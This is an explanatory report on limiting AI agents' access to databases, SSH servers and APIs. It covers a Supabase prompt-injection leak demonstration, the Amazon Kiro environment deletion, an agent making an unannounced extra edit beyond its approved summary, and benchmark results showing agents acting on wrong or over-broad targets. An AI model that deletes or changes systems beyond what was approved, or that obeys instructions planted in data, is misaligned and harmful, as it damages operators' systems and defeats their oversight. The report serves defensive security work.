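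Supabase's post also restates the trifecta as a language model that follows instructions, tools it can call by itself, and access to sensitive data. That list leaves out untrusted text and fits almost any agent connected to company data. Willison's version is more useful for setting permissions because an operator can remove any of its three parts.

Read-only access would have stopped this leak, since the data left through a write to the database. Willison says so, and notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode. He still saw enormous risk in a read-only connection. An agent in a code editor often has other ways to send data, such as a terminal with internet access or a second connector that posts messages. Supabase writes that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

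The demonstration used a project built for the purpose, so it cannot show how often the attack works on a real company's agent. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that it knew of no reported customer leak through MCP. But a customer might not notice a leak, because each step is a query that the agent's login allows.

### Supabase's response and its current advice

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News in July 2025 with a list of added protections. He admitted that guardrails are not a perfect solution and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process. The commenter tptacek compared the approach to cleaning up a stranger's program before running it, which he said had "never, ever worked". He also thought it odd to treat the connector as the security boundary.

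By September, Supabase largely agreed. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to obey commands in the results, tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase concluded that guardrails alone are not enough and that nobody should connect an agent directly to production data.

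The same post acknowledges that people do this anyway, because many who build apps with AI never create a separate staging environment and develop on the production database. Lemkin's app worked that way too.

In May 2026, Supabase's documentation still advised against connecting to production and recommended a development database with invented or disguised data. For anyone who must connect to real data, it recommended read-only mode. It also advised users to limit the connector to one project, switch off groups of tools the work does not need, and approve each tool call by hand. Supabase warned in its September post that people tire of approving calls, and that an attacker may try to keep the important part of a request off the screen.

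Supabase's read-only mode is stronger than a session setting, because the connector runs SQL as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write. The mode also disables tools that make other changes, such as pausing a project or deploying code. Supabase's instructions from July 2026 recommend read-only mode "by default", but the connector applies it only if its web address includes the right parameter. The addresses that users copy from Supabase's dashboard or documentation include it. An address with no parameters gives the agent write access to every project in the account.

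The connector's credential may allow writes even in read-only mode. A company that registers its own app for the connector has to grant write access to every available scope, because the server does not yet support finer-grained scopes. Supabase's software then enforces the read-only restriction. An agent that can edit the file containing the connector's address may be able to remove the read-only parameter before its next session.

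### Integrity and confidentiality

The two cases involve different kinds of harm. Lemkin's database lost its integrity, meaning its contents were no longer what he had authorised. In the Supabase demonstration, the records stayed intact apart from the message the agent added, but confidentiality failed because someone saw data they had no right to see. Removing write access protects the database's integrity, but confidentiality also depends on which rows and columns the agent can read and where it can send the results.

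| Control | The Replit deletion | The leak in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A login with no write grants | Prevents it | Blocks the route used, leaves any other open |
| A read replica as the agent's only database | Prevents it | The same |
| Views that leave out tokens and other secrets | No effect on tables the agent can write to | Keeps the tokens out of reach |
| A row policy limited to the customer who sent the ticket | Could limit the loss to that customer's rows | The attacker can get only their own records |
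| No tools that can contact outside systems | No effect | No effect alone, but closes the other routes once writes are blocked |
| A development database with invented data | Prevents it | Leaves nothing worth taking |

The row policy can limit the agent to one customer's records while it handles that customer's ticket. An injected instruction may still succeed, but it can only return what the sender was already entitled to see. This requires the support system to pass the customer's identity to the database in a way the agent cannot alter. A session setting would not work, because the agent could change it.

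Read access to a database can also give an agent write access to other services. The private table in the demonstration held tokens for other services, and an agent with read-only access could still use them, much as the PocketOS agent used the token it found. Tables of passwords, tokens and login sessions should be the first to be excluded from an agent's role.

Supabase's advice to stay away from production is sound for building apps, but it doesn't fit much DevOps work. The slow checkout occurs only in production, and a development copy with a few hundred invented orders would run the same query in milliseconds. So the agent has to read something from the live system. Query statistics, the table structure and a few columns of recent orders are enough, and none of these needs to include text that customers wrote.

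Logs are harder to restrict. The agent needs them for the diagnosis, and Supabase's connector can still fetch them in read-only mode, along with any text an attacker has planted in them. An operator who cannot keep untrusted text away from the agent has to limit which private data it can read and where it can send that data. Even then, if an outside company runs the model, that company receives every row the agent reads, regardless of the database permissions.

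## SSH access: short-lived certificates and keys the agent never holds

An SSH server mainly checks who is logging in. After that, the account's operating-system permissions determine what the user can do, whereas a PostgreSQL server checks every query against the permissions of the role that sent it.

HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* describes an incident-response agent handling one fault, in a run dated 15 May 2026. HashiCorp, now part of IBM, sells both products used in the demonstration, Vault and Boundary. Vault stores and issues secrets, and Boundary is a proxy that people and programs use to connect to private servers.

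The run began when Datadog, a monitoring service, reported that a web application had failed its health check. The agent, which ran on the operator's workstation, connected to the web server over SSH and ran five commands, which showed the service's state, its last 30 log lines, its configuration file and the result of a health check. The configuration file contained the line `PORT=not-a-number`, so the application could not start. The agent then queried a PostgreSQL database and reported that the fault affected four customers with 2,915 users between them. It proposed a fix and waited until the operator typed "yes". It then rewrote the file, restarted the service and confirmed that the health check passed.

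This vendor demonstration uses a fault that is easy to diagnose, so it shows how the access works but not how an agent behaves when the diagnosis is hard.

### What a static key on disk permits

HashiCorp presents its design as an alternative to the usual arrangement, in which such an agent holds static SSH keys with broad permissions. Suppose the operator had saved a private key on the workstation and added its public half to the web server's `authorized_keys` file. If that entry had no restrictions, the agent could run any command the account could, including any the account may run as root, the system's administrator, through sudo. It could also connect through the server to machines that the workstation cannot reach directly. If administrators had listed the key on twenty servers, the agent could do the same on all of them.

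A copy of the key file works as well as the original. The OpenBSD project, which develops OpenSSH, warns in its server manual that a stolen key "permits an intruder to log in from anywhere in the world".

Persistent access, which nobody revokes when the agent's task is done, seems to be common. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of the developers surveyed "grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials". The survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers, so the 40% represents about 200 people.

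Atwell gives the wording of several survey questions, but not of this one. "Persistent access" would cover both a read-only key to a test server and an administrator's key to production. 1Password elsewhere attributes the same 40% to "technical employees", which would include the IT and security half. The company also has a commercial interest in the finding. Mitchell (2026), in *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*, reported that it launched a tool for removing standing access one day after the survey appeared.

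### Restricting a static key

An administrator can restrict a static key without buying anything. The agent should first get its own account on the web server, so that its file permissions, sudo rights and log entries are separate from the operator's. The administrator can then put options in front of the key in `authorized_keys`. For the diagnosis, the line might be:

```text
restrict,from="10.0.5.20",expiry-time="202605151830Z",command="/usr/local/bin/web-diagnose" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... incident-agent
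```

The `restrict` option turns off interactive terminals and every kind of forwarding, and will also cover any restrictions OpenBSD adds later. The `from` option limits the key to the listed address, and `expiry-time` makes the server reject it after 18:30 UTC that day. The `command` option makes the server run one program at every login, whatever the client asked for. Here it is a script that prints the service's state, its recent log lines and the result of the health check.

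A forced command does not turn off forwarding, so the line needs `restrict` as well. In release 10.3, OpenSSH (2026) added a warning about this to the manual for `ForceCommand`, the equivalent setting in the server's configuration.

These options work, but somebody has to edit a file on every server for each task. The file also normally belongs to the account it controls access to, so an agent that obtained a full shell in that account could add another key with no restrictions. The administrator should keep the file where only root can change it.

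### Certificates for one account and fifteen minutes

With SSH certificates, the administrator sets up each server once to accept certificates from a certificate authority, which is a key pair whose private key signs other public keys. The administrator copies the authority's public key to each server and names that file in the server's `TrustedUserCAKeys` setting. The server then accepts any key that the authority has signed, within the limits written in the certificate.

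For each task, the agent's software generates a new key pair and sends the public half to a signing service. The service checks whether the task is allowed, adds the account name and time limits, and signs the resulting certificate. At login, the server checks the signature, then checks that the certificate names the requested account and that the current time is within the limits (valid after ≤ current time < valid before, according to FreeBSD's copy of the format description). The agent's software must also prove that it holds the private half, so a thief cannot log in with the certificate alone.

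OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* documents the signing command. A signing service could issue a certificate for the diagnosis like this:

```sh
ssh-keygen -s agent_ca \
  -I incident-agent-alert-1042 \
  -z 1042 \
  -n agent-diagnose \
  -V +15m \
  -O clear \
  -O force-command=/usr/local/bin/web-diagnose \
  -O source-address=10.0.5.20/32 \
  agent_key.pub
```

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-s agent_ca` | Signs with the authority's private key |
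| `-I` | Sets a label that the server writes to its log when the agent logs in |
| `-z` | Sets a serial number, which an administrator can use to revoke the certificate early |
| `-n` | Allows login to the account `agent-diagnose` only |
| `-V +15m` | Makes the certificate valid for 15 minutes from now |
| `-O clear` | Removes the default permissions for terminals and forwarding |
| `-O force-command` | Runs the diagnostic script, whatever command the client sends |
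| `-O source-address` | Limits logins to one network address |
| `agent_key.pub` | Is the agent's public key, which the authority signs |

The defaults are much looser. Without `-V`, the certificate is valid from 1970 to what OpenBSD calls "the distant future". Before OpenSSH 10.3, released in April 2026, a certificate made without `-n` named no account and could log in to any account whose `authorized_keys` file trusted the authority that signed it. Servers that trusted the authority through `TrustedUserCAKeys` were never affected.

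An expired certificate cannot open a new connection, as HashiCorp notes in its guide to managing SSH at scale, but expiry does not close a session that is already open. With a forced command, the session normally ends when the script does. A certificate that opens a shell needs a separate limit on session length.

Anyone who holds the authority's private key can sign a certificate for any account on the servers that trust it, so the signing command has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach. HashiCorp's *Signed SSH certificates* explains how to use Vault for this. Vault generates the authority's keys and signs the public keys that clients send, within limits an administrator sets in a role. Certificates under the sample role last 30 minutes by default, but the role sets no maximum and lets the client request any account name and port forwarding. For the incident agent, an administrator should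 set a maximum lifetime, allow only the account `agent-diagnose` and disallow forwarding.

Short lifetimes can also cause outages. In Atwell's survey, 38% of respondents said their companies had suffered disruptions or delays from problems with non-human accounts' credentials, such as expiry or revocation. One network administrator described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired and nobody noticed. An agent that opens a new connection for each command might rewrite a service's configuration file and then be unable to restart the service if the agent's certificate expires in between.

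### Sudo rules, and why a command list can permit too much

The agent needed sudo to rewrite the file and restart the service. An administrator can limit the repair account to particular sudo commands. The restart is easy to limit because the rule can contain the entire command, including the service's name, so the account can't use sudo to restart anything else.

Access to the configuration file is harder to limit. The agent wrote it with `tee`, which copies text into a file. If the sudo rule allowed `tee` with any file name, the account could overwrite any file on the server. The agent had read the file with `cat`, which can read every secret on the machine when it runs as root.

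Naming the one permitted file in the rule fixes this, but the agent still chooses what to write there. The service loads its settings from that file, so the agent may gain partial control of the service by changing them. Other programs, including many text editors, are risky because they can start further programs, which also run as root. A list of ten familiar commands can therefore permit far more than an administrator would guess from their names.

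It is safer to let the repair account use sudo only to run one script, which root alone can edit. The script would take a port number, check that it is valid, change that one line, restart the service and report the result of the health check. It must treat whatever the agent sends as data and never execute it.

Such a script would also have prevented an unannounced change in HashiCorp's demonstration. In its summary, the agent proposed restoring the port and restarting the service, but its command replaced the whole file and also changed `MESSAGE=broken` to `MESSAGE=healthy`. The extra change was harmless here, but an operator who read only the summary would have approved it unknowingly.

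The drawback is that somebody has to write the script before the fault occurs. If the agent finds a fault that no script covers, a person has to make the repair or approve wider access for the agent.

### How a broker logs in for the agent

Even with a 15-minute certificate, the agent's machine holds a private key that the agent may be able to read. A credential broker avoids this. In HashiCorp's demonstration, the process runs roughly as follows:

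1. The agent's application logs in to Boundary with a short-lived credential and requests a session on the web server.
2. Boundary checks whether this identity may connect to that server.
3. Vault issues a short-lived SSH certificate, and Boundary uses it to log in to the server.
4. Boundary passes commands and output between the agent and the server. The agent never receives the certificate or its private key.
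5. When the session ends, Boundary removes the account it created for that session.

The agent still holds its credential for Boundary, and a thief who copied it could open sessions until it expired. HashiCorp writes that an intercepted short-lived credential "cannot be used to cause damage", but this is true only after the credential expires.

The demonstration used separate Boundary accounts for the web server, the database and the later repair. Each account's name includes the operator's username and the time, so the log shows who started each session. But two Boundary accounts can log in to a server as the same Linux user, with the same sudo rights. The agent used sudo during the diagnosis, and if that session's sudo rights were as wide as the repair session's, the agent could have restarted the service before anyone approved it.

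Boundary controls who can connect to which server, and the server's own rules have to limit which commands can run inside a session. The approval prompt appears to come from the agent's application, and the agent might be able to bypass that prompt. To make approval binding, an operator could configure the signing service to issue the repair credential only after a person approves the plan.

Boundary also records interactive SSH sessions for administrators to replay, and lets them end a live session. The proxy makes the recording, so an agent with root access to the web server cannot erase it from there. HashiCorp says playback for other protocols will follow. Until then, the agent's database queries would appear in the access log at most. A recording is mainly useful for investigating afterwards, because a harmful command can finish before anyone watching can react.

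For API calls, a broker running outside the agent's environment can add the key to each request. The agent's code names a stored connection, such as the company's GitHub account, and sends a request without a key. The broker checks the destination against the address registered for that connection. If they match, it adds the key and returns the provider's response. Otherwise, the request goes out without the key.

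Some tools offer weaker protection. Biometric Update's *1Password Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes one for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The tool gives the secret to an approved process while it runs and never writes the secret to disk. But the secret enters the model's input if the process prints it, and the agent may have written that process's code.

### A test of one API broker

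*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an API broker called Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker, and they ran the tests in their own account.

Two experiments took place in the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent's Python code runs. One had a connection to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. The experiments used a fixed set of probes, and the expected result of each was written down beforehand. No language model tried to find the keys.

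The GitHub request succeeded, although the code supplied no key. The authors then searched 20 environment variables, 12 file locations that often hold credentials, and the request as the code had prepared it, and found no keys. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back. OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to either connection, rejected their requests as unauthenticated. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

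The FRED connection failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this failure and score it separately from the 16 security probes. It also weakens their evidence because, as they explain, a leak test needs a successful authenticated call alongside it, and the FRED experiment had none. A vault that sent no key would have passed the same leak tests. The stronger evidence therefore comes from the GitHub experiment, though its planned probes did not include the search of file locations. Neither experiment tested redirects, which might carry a key from an approved address to another.

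Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a five-point scale. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault does not reduce what a valid key allows. These scores are their own judgments rather than results from their experiments, which sent only read requests to outside services and so never tested misuse. They say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against such a vault.

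### Agyn's separate containers

A company can also keep secrets in a process next to the agent. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The agent's tool servers run in neighbouring containers. The platform puts each secret only into the container that needs it, which is usually a tool server's and never the agent's.

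If Agyn ran the incident agent, a tool server could hold the SSH key and the agent would send it requests. An attacker who took over one tool server would get that server's secrets but could not look inside the other containers. The agent's access would depend on the server's tools, which could range from restarting one named service to running any command over SSH, practically a full shell.

Agyn also gives each agent a new network identity when it starts, and a policy limits which services that identity can reach. By default, Agyn stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes the identity. The agent's working files remain for its next run, so they could still contain a password the agent copied from a server's configuration.

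Benkovich and Valkov claim that on the Agyn platform, even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They support this with a table comparing the features of Agyn and four other platforms, but they report no attempt to attack Agyn.

### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker that hides the key doesn't prevent an agent from following malicious instructions. If an attacker plants an instruction in the web server's log and the incident agent responds by stopping the service, Boundary would log in as usual, and the server would run the command if the account had permission. In Atwell's survey, 47% of developers agreed that an agent of theirs had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. Boundary does limit the damage to the servers it lets the agent reach and to the length of the session. A stolen static key has neither limit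 unless an administrator added one.

A broker only prevents leaks of the credentials it manages. When the incident agent printed the configuration file, everything in it entered the model's input. The file contained only a port and a message, but if it had also contained a database password, the agent could have used that password directly, as the PocketOS agent used the token it found on disk.

An agent that cannot copy a key may still be able to create one. If it can write to an `authorized_keys` file, it can add a key that still works after Boundary has closed the session and removed its account. An API that issues new tokens carries the same risk, so the agent should not have permission to create credentials.

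An administrator can close this route by turning off `authorized_keys` files on the web server and accepting only certificates from the authority. A firewall rule that accepts SSH connections only from Boundary would then keep the agent from bypassing the proxy.

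## Amazon's Kiro: an agent working with an engineer's permissions

The agent in HashiCorp's demonstration used accounts that Boundary had created for the job. Starting an agent inside an engineer's own login is quicker, but the agent can then do whatever the engineer can. Amazon seems to have allowed this with Kiro, its AI coding tool, before an interruption at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025.

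### The interruption and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times reported the interruption on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use. This was in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

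Amazon replied the next day. It confirmed that AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, had a disruption in one of AWS's 39 regions, and said that no customer had asked about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China. Amazon calls the event brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

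The two accounts largely agree about permissions. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. An AWS spokesperson said in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". An AWS role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session.

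According to the Financial Times, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the peer approves only the login, the agent can still delete something once the session is open. To have a chance of stopping that, the peer would have to review the change itself.

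The newspaper reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson later said that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Nobody has published what the agent did in that case.

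### Autonomy or misconfigured access

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". On this view, the mistake was letting an agent choose and carry out a drastic repair alone. Amazon blames the engineer's access settings and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before every action.

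Both explanations can be true, since the deletion required both the agent's decision and a role that allowed it. Amazon is right that a script with the same role could have deleted the environment. But an engineer can check a script's commands in advance, which isn't possible with an agent's commands. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures.

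If Amazon's explanation is right, the company only needs to correct the role, and Kiro can keep working with engineers' permissions. If the employees' explanation is right, even a correctly configured role may be too broad for an agent, because engineers sometimes have good reason to delete a production environment and their role may have to allow it.

The Decoder doubts Amazon's "user error" explanation because Amazon added safeguards only afterwards. That is weak evidence, since companies also add safeguards after ordinary human mistakes. The missing second approval is a better argument against Amazon's account, because Amazon decides whether its engineers need one.

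Amazon has an internal postmortem of the event, according to the Financial Times, and a few records could settle most of the dispute. The most useful would be a record of the permissions Amazon intended the role to have. If those also allowed the deletion, the misconfiguration did not cause the outage. Kiro's approval settings and the session log would show whether a person saw the deletion before it ran. Amazon's rules from December would show whether an engineer needed a colleague's approval to make the same change by hand.

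AWS does publish such records for large failures. It released a summary three days after its October 2025 outage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. But The Stack counts only about one full public postmortem a year, so one for Cost Explorer is unlikely. Logs would be better evidence than a written summary, which people can edit. Fortune (2026) describes an internal document about later outages on Amazon's retail site that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reports that somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

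### Borrowed, delegated and separate identities

An agent can work inside a person's session, as Kiro seems to have done. It can also act on the person's behalf with a token that carries only some of their rights, or have its own identity.

| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the logs show | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's session | Everything the person can | The person's name | End the person's sessions or replace their credentials, which interrupts their work too |
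| A token issued on the person's behalf | The part of the person's access that the token covers | The person and the agent, if the system records both | Withdraw the token and leave the person's login alone |
| The agent's own account | Whatever its roles allow, whoever is asking | The agent, and the person only if the software adds the name | Disable the agent's account |

Agents often borrow a session by default, because an agent that a developer starts on a laptop runs under the developer's account. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same objection as Thakker, that nobody can then prove whether the agent or the person took an action. If Kiro worked this way, an investigator would need Kiro's own records to tell its deletion from commands the engineer typed.

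A delegated token usually comes from OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens that Railway also uses. Revoking the token may not stop the agent immediately, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time and keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

An agent that answers alerts at night needs its own account, because nobody is there to delegate access to it. That account can give people access they should not have. For example, a trainee who isn't allowed to deploy can ask the agent to do it if the agent has permission.

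Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets an agent sign in alone, on behalf of a user, or through a user account made for the agent, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). Entra keeps permissions in each agent's identity, but it keeps sign-in credentials in a "blueprint" that several agents can share. A thief who stole a blueprint's credentials might be able to act as any of those agents, and disabling one of them would not be enough to stop the thief. Microsoft blocks agent identities from many high-privilege roles and permissions, and administrators cannot consent to those permissions for an agent.

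None of these arrangements helps when the agent only gives advice. Amazon said one of the retail outages involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so the engineer's permissions applied.

### The intersection of two sets of permissions

Thakker advised that an agent working for an engineer should be able to do only what both the agent and the engineer are permitted to do.

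Suppose an engineer at the online shop can read, deploy and delete in both staging and production. The agent's role lets it read in both but deploy only to staging.

| Permission | Engineer (E) | Agent's role (A) | Agent working for the engineer (E ∩ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read staging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy to staging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy to production | Yes | No | No |
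| Delete in staging | Yes | No | No |
| Delete in production | Yes | No | No |

The engineer has six permissions, and the engineer's agent has three. If an administrator mistakenly gives the engineer's role too much access, the agent gains nothing, because its own role has not changed. This arrangement would have protected Cost Explorer from a mistake in the engineer's role, as long as Kiro's own role did not allow the deletion.

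If a trainee may only read staging, the intersection contains only that permission, so the agent cannot deploy for the trainee even though its own role would allow it. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent with permissions B, the second agent can use only E ∩ A ∩ B, which is never larger than E ∩ A. NIST's post describes a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to narrow permissions in this way as one agent delegates to the next.

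The calculation gives no protection if the agent can also use the engineer's own session, because a request sent through that session has all six permissions. The check also has to happen outside the agent's software. Microsoft advises every system that receives a request to check the role and scope again, and not to trust the software that passed the request on.

Permission names can also be misleading. A permission to deploy may include some deletion, because many deployment tools delete a resource and build a new one when they cannot change a setting in place. In the example, this could damage only staging. If production needs rebuilding, the agent can write the plan and the engineer can run it.

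### Guidance from NIST and Microsoft

NIST's guidance on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. The project would cover how to tell agents from people, delegate a person's authority to an agent, and link each logged action to the agent that took it.

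In their draft, they also ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, which is the difficulty with the slow checkout. Another of their questions is how to tie an agent's identity to the person who authorises its actions. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of them and is still inviting comments. The project is meant to produce a practical guide showing example systems built from commercial products.

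NIST takes a clearer position in a later post that draws on those responses. It says agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from several governments' cyber agencies also calls for a distinct identity for each agent. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reviews filings to a separate NIST inquiry in which companies make the same recommendation. Some of those companies, such as Okta, sell identity services and would profit from such a rule.

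Microsoft's post of July 2026 recommends giving each agent a lasting identity, with a written purpose and a named person who answers for it. An agent would normally have a minimal role, receive a wider one for a particular job, and lose the wider role when the job ends. Microsoft also recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and making repairs, and a further approval for deletions.

Microsoft says each log entry should include the agent's identity, the role it used, the scope in force, the resource, the action, and the user it was acting for. A shared reference number should link the agent's request to the change in the system that carried it out. Amazon could use such entries for the Cost Explorer session to show whether Kiro or the engineer sent the deletion and which role allowed it. Amazon would also need to keep the prompt, because the entries would not show what the engineer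 had asked for.

Microsoft also tells companies to practise switching an agent off. The switch has to invalidate tokens the agent already holds, and a company that has never tested this may not know whether the tokens stop working.

### Who should enforce the limits

The companies that build, use and host agents can each assume that one of the others enforces the limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), addresses this in a companion report on agents. The Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

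The companion report divides the work as follows:

- The agent's developer builds the agent so that its permissions fit the current task, adds checks before each tool call, and builds the means for an agent to prove who authorised it.
- The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to work, sets the limits for its own systems, decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and manages the agent's credentials.
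- The cloud platform provides isolated environments with restricted files and network access. It also ties credentials to those environments, so that a stolen one does not work elsewhere.

Whoever controls the product should enforce the isolation. This is the agent's developer for its own products, and the deployer and the cloud platform together for any others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, so this division of responsibility is not binding.

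Amazon held all three positions at AWS. It built Kiro, its engineers used Kiro on its own service, and the service ran on its own cloud. Amazon replied that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take", which leaves each engineer to set the limit. Under the companion report's division of responsibility, Amazon, as deployer, should have set that limit, including a requirement for fresh authorisation before a deletion.

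A company outside Amazon that uses Kiro on its own AWS account is the deployer. Amazon can supply the approval prompts and the tools for defining roles, but the company has to decide whether Kiro gets its own role or works with an engineer's permissions.

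## UnderspecBench: what agents do with vague DevOps instructions

The AWS engineers reportedly gave Kiro a problem and left it to choose the repair. Everyday DevOps requests can be vaguer than that. An engineer may write "restart the stuck one" and expect a colleague to know which service that means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do with such requests. The agents often picked a resource that seemed to fit and acted on it without checking.

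### The tasks and their wordings

UnderspecBench has 69 task families, each a routine job such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, the known behaviour of a tool, or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). The tasks that delete data, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

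Ji and colleagues gave each task 32 wordings by combining four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of blast radius. This produced 2,208 prompts across 69 tasks. They wrote the most precise wording of each task by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases. The three variations correspond to the action, the object and the environment, which are three of the things a NIST model of access control checks before it allows a request. A vague prompt therefore leaves open some of what whoever grants access has to decide.

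One task is to restart a deployment in development. Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines, treats each application as a "deployment" and sorts deployments into namespaces, such as one for development and one for production. The wordings below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Wording | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Restart the deployment checkout-api in the dev namespace and change nothing else." | Nothing |
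| "Restart the checkout deployment." | Which namespace, and which deployment if several have "checkout" in their names |
| "Restart the old one." | Which of several deployments the engineer means |
| "The old one is acting up again, please sort it out." | Also whether to restart it, roll it back or delete it |

A version with a higher blast radius would add that other teams or customers depend on the system. The environment and the correct action stay the same in all 32 versions.

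Each run took place in an isolated container, with the agent set to work without asking for confirmation. A script then compared the environment before and after the run and checked the command log. If the agent restarted checkout-api in dev and did nothing else, the run was a safe success. If it restarted a different deployment, the run hit a wrong target. If it restarted everything in dev, the run was over-broad, even though checkout-api was included. A run could be both over-broad and on a wrong target.

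### How often agents crossed a boundary

In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it crossed at least one boundary, meaning that it hit a wrong target, acted too broadly, or both. The paper's abstract presents this range as a percentage of runs in general, but the share of all runs is 27.0–46.3%. The table gives both percentages for the five pairings of model and agent software. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with different companies' models.

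| Model and software | Acted | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs that acted | Asked a question, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
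| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe successes, at 36.8% of its runs, so it would probably rank first on a test that counted only finished tasks. It also crossed boundaries most often, because it almost always acted.

The next table compares the most precise and the vaguest wording of each element. The last three columns are shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

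| Element | Wording | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Most precise | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target | Vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent | Most precise | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent | Vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Blast radius | Contained | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Blast radius | Shared or production | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

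These figures pool the five pairings and give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, so the agents look somewhat more likely to act than they would in an equally weighted average.

A vague target lowered safe success by far the most, from about 48% with the most precise target to about 5% with the vaguest, counting all runs. Some of this fall was unavoidable. If the prompt specifies only "the old one" and several deployments fit, an agent that acts can only guess, and the scoring accepts only one of them. The agents' mistake was to act in 59.5% of these runs when they could have asked.

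Vague intent mattered less, because an agent can often infer what to do once it knows which resource the engineer means.

Higher stakes made almost no difference. This doesn't prove that agents ignore danger, because only the prompt changed, not the files and services in the container, and an agent is right to carry out a precise order to restart a production service. But an agent that took the warning seriously should at least have chosen its target more carefully, and the share of actions on a wrong target stayed at about 37%.

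### Why agents fail to ask

When the agents did not act, they usually asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run. They refused in at most 2.5% of any pairing's runs. A language model classified these endings, and a person independently classified 100 of them without seeing its labels. Their labels matched on 85, and the person could not classify seven. Six of the 20 endings that the model had labelled as refusals were actually questions, so refusals may be even rarer.

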